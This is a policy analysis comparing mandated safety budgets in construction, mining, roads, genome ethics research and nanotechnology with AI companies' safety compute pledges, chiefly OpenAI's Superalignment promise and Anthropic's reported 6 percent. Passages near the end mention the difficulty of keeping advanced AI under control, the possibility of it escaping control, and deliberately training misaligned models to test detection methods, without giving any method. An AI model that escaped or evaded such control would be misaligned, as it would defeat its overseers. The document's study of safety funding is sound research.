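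The rule can also miss whole types of contract. Under a unit-price contract, the client agrees on a price for each piece of work and orders it as needed. In March 2022, when the national rule was 34 years old, Seoul's city government made the safety cost mandatory in its unit-price contracts (Lim, *Seoul City Implements Measures to Improve Construction Environment*).

#### What happened to accidents in South Korea

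이 and colleagues write that the scheme contributed greatly to reducing accidents in construction. They state this as background and give no comparison that could separate the scheme's effect from the effects of better equipment, stricter inspection or changes in the kind of building work. Moon reports in *Safety and Health Corporation and Public Procurement Service Join Hands* that more than three decades after the scheme began, construction still accounted for more than half of South Korea's deaths from workplace accidents. The scheme clearly didn't bring construction close to the safety of other industries, but this doesn't show that it failed, since construction is dangerous everywhere and the number might have been higher without it.

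*중대형 건설현장 산업안전보건관리비 운영현황 및 개정 계상기준 적정성 검토연구*, a recent study of 144 sites run by South Korea's public housing corporation, examines whether safety budgets are large enough. It compares monthly safety spending at building and civil engineering sites by project size and stage of work, and examines how far the revised rates relieve shortages on civil engineering sites. The results help a ministry set a percentage, but they can't show whether better-funded sites have fewer accidents, because the study doesn't measure accidents. An article by 박 (2025) in the Korea Labor Institute's journal covers the safety cost together with the frequency and severity of accidents, and is the natural starting point for Korean evidence on outcomes.

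The Serious Accidents Punishment Act also complicates any estimate from the past few years. Since January 2022, company leaders can face prison if a worker dies because they neglected safety. A fall in deaths after 2022 could come from the act, from wider permitted uses, from higher rates after 2025, or from a slump in construction. Disclosure rules in force since August 2026 may provide better data. According to Asia Economy's *From August, 'Safety and Health Disclosure' Mandatory for Workplaces*, employers with at least 500 permanent workers and builders with more than 120 billion won of projects a year must publish safety information, including details of fatal accidents involving subcontractors.

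### China: a duty on twelve industries

China's safety budget requirement applies well beyond construction. The finance and emergency management ministries set the rules in *企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法* (2022), or Measures for the Extraction and Use of Enterprise Work Safety Expenses, which replaced a 2012 version. The Measures cover twelve industries, including coal mining, other mining, oil and gas, construction, hazardous chemicals, transport, metals, fireworks and electricity. Each company must set aside money at the official rate, record it as a cost and use it only to improve safety conditions.

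The base for calculating the safety budget differs by industry. Builders use the cost of building and installation work, and more dangerous work generally gets a higher rate. *安全生产投入保障与管理办法*, a model policy for building companies published by the city of Linyi, lists the national rates: 3.5 percent for mine construction, 3 percent for housing, railways and urban rail, 2.5 percent for water and power projects, 2 percent for several kinds of industrial work, and 1.5 percent for roads, ports and municipal works.

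Chemical companies use the previous year's revenue, and the rate falls as revenue grows. *安全生产费用财务管理办法* (2023), the internal rules of a lithium producer, apply 4.5 percent to the first 10 million yuan, 2.25 percent to the next 90 million, 0.55 percent to the next 900 million and 0.2 percent to everything above 1 billion. A company with 2 billion yuan of revenue therefore sets aside

$$0.45 + 2.025 + 4.95 + 2 = 9.425 \text{ million yuan},$$

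or about 0.47 percent. A company with 10 million yuan of revenue sets aside 450,000 yuan, or 4.5 percent. This makes sense if every plant needs certain basic precautions whatever its size. It is a poor fit for AI if larger models are more dangerous, because the companies training them would have the lowest percentages.

Mines set aside a fixed safety sum per tonne produced. For metal mines, it is 5 yuan per tonne of ore from open pits and 15 yuan from underground. For non-metal mines, it is 3 and 8 yuan. For coal, it ranges from 5 yuan in open pits to 50 yuan in underground mines prone to sudden bursts of gas or rock. The sum per tonne stays the same when the price of coal halves, whereas a budget set as a percentage of revenue would also halve, even though the mine is just as dangerous. The closest equivalent for AI would be a safety requirement for each unit of compute used in training,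 which would not depend on a company's sales.

China has also excluded safety costs from competitive bidding. A draft rule for local railways in Chongqing, *重庆市地方铁路建设工程安全生产费用管理办法*, requires the client to list the safety cost separately at no less than 3 percent of the building and installation cost. Bidders may not reduce this amount in their bid or after they win.

#### What companies may buy, and who checks

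Another of Linyi's model documents, *20\*\*年度安全生产投入及实施情况汇总表*, shows how a builder might record its yearly safety spending. The categories include protective installations and tower crane upkeep, emergency equipment and drills, finding and fixing hazards, safety assessments, protective clothing, and training. Each entry needs an invoice or receipt.

China's national Measures do not let companies spend the money on ordinary wages and benefits, though companies can use it to reward workers who report hazards. The restriction stops companies from simply relabelling existing employees' salaries as safety spending. South Korea, by contrast, lets builders pay safety managers from the reserved budget. The Chinese rule would suit AI badly, because researchers' time is one of the main expenses of a safety programme.

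Under the Measures, a company whose unspent balance reaches three times the amount it had to set aside in the previous year stops contributing until the balance falls below that level. This keeps a company from wasting money just to empty the account. A balance near the limit is also a warning that the rate may be too high or that the company isn't doing the safety work.

Inspectors look mostly at the accounts. A 2023 notice attaching the Measures includes a form for inspections of builders. Officials enter how much companies should have set aside, how much they did set aside, how much they spent within the rules, how much they misused, and how many companies must correct something. The emergency management ministry's research centre (应急管理部研究中心) runs a national reporting system that collects figures on the money companies set aside and use. These records can show whether a company reserved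 the money and spent it on permitted uses, but the inspection form has no column for accidents.

#### What happened to accidents in China

Deaths in Chinese coal mines fell from about 2.8 per million tonnes of coal in 2005, shortly after mines were first required to set aside money for safety, to about 0.04 in 2021. That money may well have paid for some of the gas drainage, roof supports and monitoring behind this improvement. But the government also closed thousands of small mines, which had the worst records, and production moved to large, mechanised ones, so the average death rate would have fallen even if no surviving mine had changed its methods.

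Supervision also changed. According to the national safety plan of the 国务院安全生产委员会 (2022), the State Council's work safety committee, the government made several reforms in the preceding five-year period. It created the emergency management ministry from 13 functions of 11 departments, made local leaders responsible for safety, and ran campaigns in mines, chemicals, transport and other dangerous sectors. No credible study appears to separate the effect of the reserved money from the effects of these changes. Because whole industries must reserve the money, a researcher would need to compare companies facing different rates, or follow what happened when a rate changed.

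### The United States: choosing which roads to fix

The American programme, the Highway Safety Improvement Program, places more emphasis on deciding where safety money should go. It took its present form in 2005. Congress gives each state a sum for highways and divides most of it between several purposes by formula. Under the 2021 infrastructure law, the safety programme gets about 6.7 percent of what remains after some deductions, or roughly $3 billion a year nationally. States spend this money mainly on physical changes to roads, such as barriers, rumble strips, better lighting and safer junctions. They may use up to 10 percent of it for other work, such as education and enforcement.

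States must choose projects through a plan based on crash data, but they may transfer up to half of their safety money to other highway purposes. A state with $100 million in safety money could therefore keep only $50 million for safety, which would cut a reserve of 6.7 percent to about 3.4 percent. A state loses some of this freedom if it neither meets its safety targets nor makes significant progress towards them. It must then spend an amount equal to an earlier year's safety allocation on safety projects alone. If pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles make up at least 15 percent of a state's road deaths, the state must spend at least 15 percent of its safety money on protecting them.

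This arrangement gives managers some flexibility only while results are good. An AI company could apply a similar rule using tests of its models, though the effect depends on who sets the targets. States set their own, and a company that did the same would have a reason to choose easy ones.

#### What happened to road deaths

National figures don't show whether the programme works, because the apparent result depends on the years chosen and other changes also affected road deaths. Deaths fell from about 43,500 in 2005 to about 32,500 in 2011, then rose to about 43,000 in 2021, even though Congress had nearly doubled the programme's money in 2012. Over the same period, the recession after 2008 reduced driving, cars became safer, and dangerous driving increased during the pandemic.

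Studies of individual sites face a different problem. Engineers naturally choose junctions that have recently had many crashes, and some of those junctions were simply unlucky. Their crash counts will tend to fall the next year even if nobody touches them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The usual correction, known as the empirical Bayes method, combines the site's own record with the average for similar sites:

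$$\text{expected crashes} = w \times \text{average for similar sites} + (1-w) \times \text{crashes at this site}$$

The weight *w* is larger when the site's own record is less reliable. Suppose a junction had 12 crashes in three years, similar junctions average 4, and *w* is 0.4. Without any improvement, the expected number for the next three years is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.8. If the state rebuilds the junction and then records 7 crashes, a simple before-and-after comparison gives a fall of 42 percent. The fall from the expected 8.8 is about 20 percent, so more than half of the apparent benefit would have happened without the rebuilding.

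The same method helps states decide where to spend. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of the Federal Highway Safety Improvement Program* (Wu, Himes and Pietrucha, 2013) compared fatal crashes before and after the programme began and examined how the results varied with the way states ran it. Fatal crashes fell most in states that used detailed road records and the empirical Bayes method to pick dangerous sites. States with more years of crash data also did better.

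This is the most useful finding for anyone designing a reserved budget, because it covers how states used the money as well as whether they had it. But it is a correlation across states. Every state received the programme, so there was no comparison group. States that keep good crash records probably also have more capable transport departments generally. The reductions also overlapped with the recession. The study supports spending some of a safety budget on finding out where the danger is, but it doesn't show how many deaths better data would prevent.

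### What an AI company could copy

Good results seem to depend less on the percentage than on other features of a scheme. Hong Kong's scheme prevents careful builders from losing contracts over the cost of safety and pays only for work that an inspector has seen. The American states with the largest falls in fatal crashes had better information about where to spend. None of the four schemes provides good evidence that a higher share, on its own, leads to fewer accidents. India also has a dedicated rail safety fund, but its experience mainly shows the need to keep the money for its purpose.

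Some AI safety work resembles safety work on a building site. A company knows that people will try to steal its models and misuse its products, and knows some of the precautions to take. It can estimate the cost of monitoring a million conversations or testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge. An outside evaluator and the product team could review incidents each week, agree on repairs and check them the following week, much as a client and builder do in Hong Kong.

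A Hong Kong builder loses its payment if it leaves a hole uncovered. The equivalent at an AI company would be for the product team to lose compute, or have its release delayed, until it completes the repairs. Cutting the safety team's compute in response to failures would weaken the people who find and fix them. The builder's client is also a separate organisation that can refuse to pay. At an AI company, the same executives usually control the safety budget and decide when to release the product, so an outside evaluator with no power over the budget or the release might find many defects and see few of them fixed.

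Research on keeping very capable AI systems under control is much less like construction. Builders know that workers fall from open edges and that guard rails prevent many of these falls. Nobody has an equally reliable list of the ways an advanced AI system might escape control, or a proven remedy for each. The company can't put a price on a method that works on the next model. If it pays for what it can count, such as meetings, tests or papers, it may get more of those without learning whether any of them helps.

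Managers of building sites also get quick feedback. At Hong Kong's 2007 rate, a site with 500 workers would have about 30 accidents a year, enough for a manager to notice within months if a precaution is failing. An AI company can count blocked attacks and failed tests, but it has few or no serious accidents to learn from, which limits how much anyone can infer about the largest risks.

For the same reasons, the percentages in these industries are a poor guide to the right share for AI. Hong Kong could lower its guide figure from 2 percent to about 1 percent because officials had a list of precautions and knew what each one cost. An AI company can budget the same way for monitoring, security and routine testing. But it has to set a budget for research into unsolved problems before it knows what a solution will cost or whether the research will produce one.

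## Research programmes that reserved a share for ethics and safety

Two large American research programmes had to set budgets for studying their own consequences before anyone knew how much that research would cost. The Human Genome Project, an international effort that mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, reserved a fixed share of its budget for this work from the start. The member agencies of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research on materials and devices measured in billionths of a metre, also fund research into the risks, but a House committee considered a fixed minimum for this spending in 2008 and dropped it.

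### Five percent for the ethics of genetics

James Watson, the genome project's first director at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), committed part of its budget to studying the project's effects on society while answering a reporter's question at a press conference in October 1988. He had good reason to expect public concern because of the history of eugenics, and people also worried that insurers and employers would use genetic tests to discriminate. Accounts of the decision give no calculation behind the percentage. In a retrospective quoted by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2014), Jean McEwen, who later directed the programme this money funded, recalled that it began "almost as an afterthought".

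*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces the funding of the programme, usually called ELSI after those implications. ELSI started with 3 percent of the budget of NIH's genome centre, which later became NHGRI, and the share rose to 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, the other main American partner, reserved nothing until Al Gore, then a senator, told one of its officials at a 1989 hearing that setting money aside would signal whether the department deserved to be taken seriously. It then reserved 3 percent.

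In 1993 Congress turned NIH's 5 percent into a legal floor. The law, *42 U.S.C. § 285s. Purpose of Institute*, allows one exception. The institute's director can suspend the floor for a year by certifying to two congressional committees that too few proposals meet the legal requirements for ethical and scientific review. This is a sensible way to handle limited absorptive capacity, because the institute doesn't have to fund bad proposals to reach its percentage, but the director has to explain the shortfall to Congress.

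The minimum share is calculated from the institute's extramural budget, the money it gives to outside researchers. ELSI received between 5.1 and 5.4 percent of that budget each year from 2018 to 2021. Spending this close to the minimum suggests that the minimum determines it. The programme's funding grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

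Most of this money pays for academic research. By September 1991 the genome centre had funded 25 grants and ten national conferences. Its list of topics included fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, genetic counselling, reproductive decisions and the past misuse of genetics. In 2020 about two-thirds of the budget went to projects researchers proposed themselves, and 18 percent (about $4 million) went to training. The institute has also funded specialised research centres since 2004 and a national hub for sharing ELSI research since 2019.

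The programme built a field. Dolan and colleagues write that before it there was almost no literature on the social effects of new technologies, apart from narrow technology assessments and some sociology. Researchers have since produced thousands of articles and books, and several generations of scholars have trained in the subject. Because so little work existed before, most of the programme's money probably added to what researchers would otherwise have had for these questions. But some bioethicists worried that the money would draw scholars away from other pressing problems in medicine. Other governments copied the idea. The Dutch government earmarked 4 percent of a €189 million genomics budget in 2001, and some Norwegian research programmes allocate 2 to 5 percent.

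### A secure budget and a disputed role in policy

*We have never been ELSI researchers* recounts that one of the programme's original goals was to identify the main issues and "develop policy options to address them". NIH and the Department of Energy set up a joint working group of experts in law, ethics, genetics and medicine, which ran task forces on insurance and privacy and helped steer the grants. The agencies paid for the working group from their administrative budgets, so the reserved share did not protect it.

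The working group collapsed in 1996. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned, saying that the genome centre was interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had limits because it was not a free-standing commission. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to be independent of the centre. He also called it absurd to devote 95 percent to mapping and 5 percent to social consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?" A larger share would have funded more studies but would not have removed Collins's power to veto the anthology.

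Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy commissioned an outside evaluation. In December 1996 the evaluators concluded that the group's mandate was too broad for any single body, and that a committee in the health secretary's office should take over the policy work. The remaining members resigned. The advisory groups that followed mostly reviewed the grants and suggested research priorities. The 5 percent floor stayed in force throughout, but the field had lost the group that tried to turn its research into policy.

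Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have used the evaluation to get rid of a group whose agenda no longer suited NIH, or that the evaluation may have moved policy work to more suitable places. In support of the second reading, the health department created an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998 and a broader successor later. Dolan and colleagues add that few of the new bodies were truly independent of NIH's priorities.

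Watson's own remarks encouraged the suspicion that the programme was mainly for show. *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, a paper on a later ethics programme, quotes him as saying, "It kept us from being attacked". More harshly, Andrews reported Watson as saying that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". But Andrews had left after a bitter dispute, and whatever Watson intended, the research did influence policy.

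The influence is clearest in insurance. In 1992 the working group's insurance task force sent its recommendations to the White House task force on health reform, which included them in its 1993 bill. The bill failed, but a 1996 law stopped insurers from treating a genetic predisposition as a pre-existing condition in people who were not ill. Dolan and colleagues also credit ELSI research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, better consent forms and NIH's rules for sharing genetic data. A federal advisory committee used ELSI findings in a report that became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics over gene patents. Dolan and colleagues work in the field they are assessing, and many other people shaped these decisions, so it is hard to say how much credit the research deserves.

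As early as 1992, a congressional report recommended a separate advisory commission, funded with part of the ELSI grant money. One policy scholar objected that a grants programme gave a say only to people who could apply for grants, and called academics "dangerously naive" about public policy. In 2005 the institute's own advisers wrote that a research programme inside the government could not legally develop and present effective policy recommendations on the full range of issues, although that had been the original goal.

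Defenders reply that a commission would have produced less knowledge. Any American scholar could apply for a grant, and ELSI researchers could follow the science closely as it developed. Dolan and colleagues think agencies outside NIH should make national policy, but that it would be a mistake to judge the programme by its direct effect on policy. They want the funder to say clearly who is responsible for turning findings into proposals. This seems right to me, since a historian or philosopher who wins a grant may have neither the skills nor the contacts to draft a law.

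### The campaign for 10 percent of nanotechnology research

The law set no minimum for spending on nanotechnology risk research. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, explains in *Nanotechnology* (2008) that the National Nanotechnology Initiative has no research money of its own and cannot tell its member agencies what to fund, so each agency decides for itself. In 2006 the agencies reported spending $37.7 million on environmental, health and safety research, about 3 percent of their $1.3 billion for nanotechnology.

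Nanotechnology raised safety concerns because tiny particles can behave quite differently from larger pieces of the same substance. Some can enter cells, and some may cross from the blood into the brain. In his testimony on *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Maynard (2008), chief science adviser to a think-tank project on nanotechnology, asked Congress to reserve at least 10 percent of the nanotechnology research budget for safety research. That was roughly $150 million a year out of about $1.5 billion. Maynard wanted at least $50 million of it to go to urgent questions from regulators and industry, a figure he based on an assessment of short-term research needs. The rest would pay for exploratory work within a national strategy.

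Bart Gordon, who chaired the House science committee, put the 10 percent minimum in a draft bill. *Lawmakers fret over health, safety impacts of nanotechnology* (Physics Today, 2008) reports that Floyd Kvamme, co-chair of the president's science advisory council, called the approach "arbitrary" and "overly prescriptive". He argued that officials could not neatly separate safety projects from other research, and that a coordinating body could not enforce a percentage on agencies that set their own budgets. He expected the safety share to keep rising anyway, as industry took over more of the applied research.

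The White House opposed the minimum too, but its budget request for 2009 had already proposed raising safety research to $76 million, or 5 percent. In May the committee approved the bill without the 10 percent rule. The House passed it in June by 407 to 6, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *House Amends Nano Law to Strengthen Focus on Health, Environmental Risks* (2008). The group still welcomed the bill for its changes to planning and transparency.

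Kvamme's forecast looked right for a while, as the reported share reached about 5 percent in 2010 without a legal minimum. Outside pressure may have helped. Non-governmental groups had urged a higher priority for safety research at a House hearing in October 2007, a few months before the White House proposed its increase.

### Which projects counted

The reported figures were disputed. GAO's auditors read the descriptions of 119 projects that five agencies had counted as safety research in 2006 and found that 22, worth about $7 million, were mainly about something else. Several used nanotechnology to filter water or clean up polluted soil, and two developed workplace sensors, including ones for toxic gases. These projects might well protect people, but they would not show whether nanomaterials were dangerous.

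The agencies attributed the misclassification to a change in the initiative's categories. Until 2004 the initiative had a category for research on environmental improvement. The new categories didn't include one, so officials moved the projects to the closest available category. The figures also excluded 15 projects on the risks of nanomaterials that the Food and Drug Administration ran between 2004 and 2007, because the agency had no separate research budget.

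Maynard used a stricter test and counted $13 million of "highly relevant" risk research in 2006, about 1 percent of the total. His project found another $16 million that was "substantially relevant", bringing its count to $29 million, close to the official figure after GAO's corrections. He also noted that the initiative had elsewhere claimed about five times his $13 million. The 2006 share therefore ranged from 1 to 5 percent, depending on the definition.

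GAO recommended clearer guidance, but its second audit, *Nanotechnology* (2012), still questioned 43 of 236 projects from 2010, or 18 percent, the same proportion as in 2006. The National Science Foundation told the auditors that it counted projects with some relevance to safety, even though the official definition covered only research primarily directed at it. No agency had a minimum to meet at the time, and a 10 percent rule would have given agencies a reason to stretch the definition further.

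More money would not have determined what to study, either. In 2007 the initiative ranked its research needs. Of 25 projects on nanomaterials in the environment under way in 2006, only 3 addressed the top-ranked need, while 11 addressed the one ranked fourth. The mismatch is partly excusable because the projects began before the ranking, but it is what one would expect when each agency chooses its own work.

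Congress required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the initiative every three years. In its 2009 review, the council concluded that the government's 2008 plan for safety research lacked the essentials of a strategy, including clear goals and a plan of action. The House Committee on Science and Technology (2008) had already complained, in its briefing for the hearing on the bill, that the plan had no timetable and no funding levels by topic or agency. In its own research strategy, published in 2012, the council warned that the initiative lacked the budgetary authority to direct safety research, and that its two roles of promoting nanotechnology and identifying the risks could conflict.

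### Stable funding without control

ELSI's funding has been much more stable. The later nanotechnology figures in the table come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). They cover "responsible development", which doesn't exactly match the earlier category.

| Fiscal year | Safety or responsible development | All nanotechnology research | Share |
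|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $37.7 million | $1.3 billion | 3 percent |
| 2010 | $90 million | $1.9 billion | 5 percent |
| 2024 | $53.9 million | $2.25 billion | 2.4 percent |
| 2025 (estimate) | $49.1 million | $2.12 billion | 2.3 percent |
| 2026 (request) | $15.5 million | $1.45 billion | 1.1 percent |

The president's 2026 request would cut nanotechnology research by 36 percent from its 2024 level and responsible development by 71 percent. The workplace safety institute, which devoted all its nanotechnology money to responsible development in 2024, would get nothing. Under a 5 percent floor, the same total would provide about $72 million for safety instead of $15.5 million. The Department of Energy's ethics grants also suggest that spending without a floor is easier to cut. The 1993 floor did not cover them, and the department eventually ended them, although the completion of the genome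 project may have been the main reason.

The nanotechnology programme had one advantage in independence, because some of its safety money came from agencies whose job is to protect people. One of these, the Environmental Protection Agency, spent 82 percent of its nanotechnology research budget on risks in 2006. But more than half of all the safety money came from the National Science Foundation, which mainly exists to advance science. ELSI researchers depend on an institute that wants genomics to succeed. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that this ruled out truly independent criticism, and that the ELSI programme gave too little attention to steering the research itself. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* cites his objection and proposes that research into deliberately altering the climate should also reserve 5 percent for ELSI work, but give it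 to independent researchers.

Neither programme gave its risk researchers power over the main research. An ELSI scholar could publish a highly critical study of genetic testing, but the grant gave the scholar no right to delay a sequencing project or change its aims. The findings took effect when Congress, a court or NIH managers chose to act on them. Nanotechnology risk researchers likewise relied on regulators, whose powers were often limited. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, could not require companies to get approval before selling products containing nanomaterials. A reserved share can therefore produce knowledge and experts, but someone has to separately grant the authority to act on that knowledge.

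There is little evidence that either programme reduced harm. The 2008 genetic discrimination law gives people protection they previously lacked, but Dolan and colleagues do not estimate how much discrimination it prevented or how much ELSI research contributed to its passage. In 2012, GAO found that the government's strategy for nanotechnology safety research had no performance measures, targets or deadlines. There was also little information on how many workers were exposed to nanomaterials or how exposure affected their health, so nobody could tell whether spending $90 million a year had made them safer.

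## What AI companies pledged, spent and disclosed

The genome institute's 5 percent is a legal minimum, calculated from an annual public budget. AI companies' safety shares have so far had much weaker backing. OpenAI announced the best-known one in July 2023 and ten months later disbanded the main team involved. Anthropic measured its share for one week in July 2026 and published the result that September.

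### OpenAI's 20 percent

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's job was to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

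OpenAI's plan for alignment research gave it a practical reason to promise compute. The company's training methods relied on people judging a model's behaviour, and it expected this to fail once models became much smarter than their judges. It therefore wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run it on a very large scale. The team would first develop a training method in which AI systems helped to judge other AI systems, then automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model, and finally train misaligned models deliberately to check that its methods caught them. All of this uses compute, and running large numbers of automated researchers would probably use the most.

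Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Outside accounts of the promise differed. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told its newsletter readers that the team had 20 percent of OpenAI's compute. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips the company hadn't yet bought. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which is less than either version suggests. Because its total compute was growing fast, that amount would soon be a much smaller share of the total.

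### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune in May 2024, reported that the Superalignment team had never received its share. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips, even though the team's allocation never came close to 20 percent. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between those reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests.

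A four-year promise therefore depended on a new negotiation every three months. In Chao and Kavadias's model, such frequent reviews disadvantage long projects.

The team also lost Sutskever, its strongest negotiator. As a board member, he voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman was back within days, and Sutskever never returned to work. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of them said that access to compute got worse after the boardroom fight, while another said that the team had struggled from the start. Both accounts could be true, and in both the team's compute depended on what its leaders could negotiate with their colleagues.

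OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work on making future, more powerful models safe. A company can reasonably hold that view, but OpenAI had promised the compute specifically for work on the safety of future systems.

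Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. The number of sources and Leike's signed account make the basic story credible, but Kahn gives no figure for what the team received.

Later accounts attribute such a figure, 1 to 2 percent, to a 2026 New Yorker article. It would fit what Kahn's sources described, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what total the percentage refers to. One percent of all the compute OpenAI had in early 2024 would have been a larger percentage of what it had secured by July 2023. The figure is also easy to confuse with a remark in Kahn's article, where one source used "1% or 2%" as a hypothetical example of how OpenAI might spread its promise over several years.

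### Twenty percent a year, or five

That source told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each year, or very little for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 provided 100 million chip-hours a year. The team would then have received the following amounts, in millions of chip-hours:

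| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |

Under the first reading, compute is capacity, and the team gets a fifth of the chips for four years. Under the other two, compute is a fixed stock, and the team uses up its fifth over four years. The same sentence can therefore describe totals that differ by a factor of four.

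Kahn's reporting contradicts the first reading, at least if the whole share was for Superalignment. It doesn't strictly contradict the second, because a team with 5 percent would also be far below 20 percent. On the third reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still have until July 2027 to meet its pledge.

Delivering most of the compute late could have made sense, since the team's own plan would probably have needed the most at the end. But if that was the schedule, OpenAI could have told the team so that it could plan accordingly. Instead, the company repeatedly refused researchers' requests for chips to run their experiments. Because the pledge was ambiguous, an outsider still can't prove from the public record in December 2026, with about seven months of the four years left, that OpenAI has broken the literal promise.

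### One team or all of safety

In the summer of 2024, a group of United States senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. OpenAI replied that it had promised to devote at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over several years. It wrote that the promise "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and that the company was still keeping it. Altman said the same publicly.

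The 2023 announcement partly supports this. OpenAI called Superalignment its main bet in basic research, but it also expected "many teams to contribute". So it hadn't explicitly promised the whole 20 percent to that team, although many readers thought it had because the opening paragraph introduced both in the same sentence.

The 2024 reply also differs from the 2023 announcement on what the compute was for. In 2023, OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The company said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and on reducing misuse, bias and disinformation. The 2024 reply used the phrase "AI safety", which covers both the new team's work and the existing work.

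The choice of definition could decide whether the promise added anything. Suppose OpenAI was already using 8 percent of its July 2023 compute for the safety of current products. If the pledge covers that work, the company needs only 12 more percentage points to reach 20. If the pledge covers only research on superintelligence, the company needs 20 points on top of the 8, minus whatever it was already using for that research. Choosing the wider definition has the same effect as the relabelling that Chen and colleagues found in Chinese company accounts, but no employee has to misreport anything. OpenAI's statement to the senators didn't break the total down by type of work, so it is impossible to tell which activities the company was counting.

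### Where the promise failed

OpenAI specified a percentage, a base and a period in its pledge, which is more than many companies do. But it published no yearly schedule and no rule for deciding which work qualified, so the team had no agreed number to point to when managers refused its requests.

The clearest failure came next, when OpenAI should have delivered the compute. If Kahn's sources are right, the team had people and projects ready but couldn't get the chips. Nobody in Kahn's account suggests that the team wasted its allocation or used it for products. As far as anyone has reported, the money and staff went where OpenAI had said they would. The shortage was in compute, the one resource the company had promised as a percentage.

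It is harder to say how much of the compute the team received was additional. According to AIwire, Leike said most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined Superalignment. Those researchers would presumably have had some compute without the pledge. The announcement also advertised jobs, so the pledge may have added researchers faster than compute. Under Tadepalli's formula, adding people without compute achieves much less than adding both.

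The team did produce useful research. In December 2023, it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, to study how humans might supervise systems smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. This suggests that the team could have used more compute than it got, though its 25 people might have struggled to use a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute if they had suddenly received it. Kahn doesn't report how much compute the team asked for.

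This history doesn't show whether a 20 percent share makes AI safer, because the team apparently never received one. It is good evidence on whether a public pledge is enough to secure the resources. OpenAI made its pledge prominently, under the names of two senior researchers, and drew severe criticism after the team collapsed. But the criticism came in May 2024, too late to help with the quarterly budgets the team had already lost.

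### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published its figures on September 17, 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. The figures measured how the company allocates compute, how much of its research AI systems do, and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic said it tracks compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

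Safety work used about 6 percent of research and development compute in the week from July 13 to July 20. IT之家 reports that the company considers this a conservative estimate, because it leaves out all work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute for safety classifiers.

These exclusions could make the safety share much lower. If another 10 percent of research compute went to work with both benefits, counting half of it as safety would raise the share from 6 to 11 percent. Anthropic's choice is similar to what Westover and Sheffield recommend for limits on capability research. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research go uncounted.

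As Anthropic warns, a share of compute can understate a lab's effort on safety. Suppose 100 of a lab's 500 researchers work on safety, and each uses about a quarter as much compute as each of the others. Safety then has 20 percent of the researchers but only about 6 percent of the compute. Anthropic's share of staff working on safety could be higher or lower than 20 percent, and someone judging its effort would want to see the shares of both staff and compute.

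The warning is fair, but it doesn't settle whether 6 percent is enough. Safety researchers may use little compute because their experiments are small, or they may run small experiments because they can't get more compute. Leike's team would have reported a low share for the second reason. A usage figure would look the same in both cases, but a record of the requests that managers refused would help to tell them apart.

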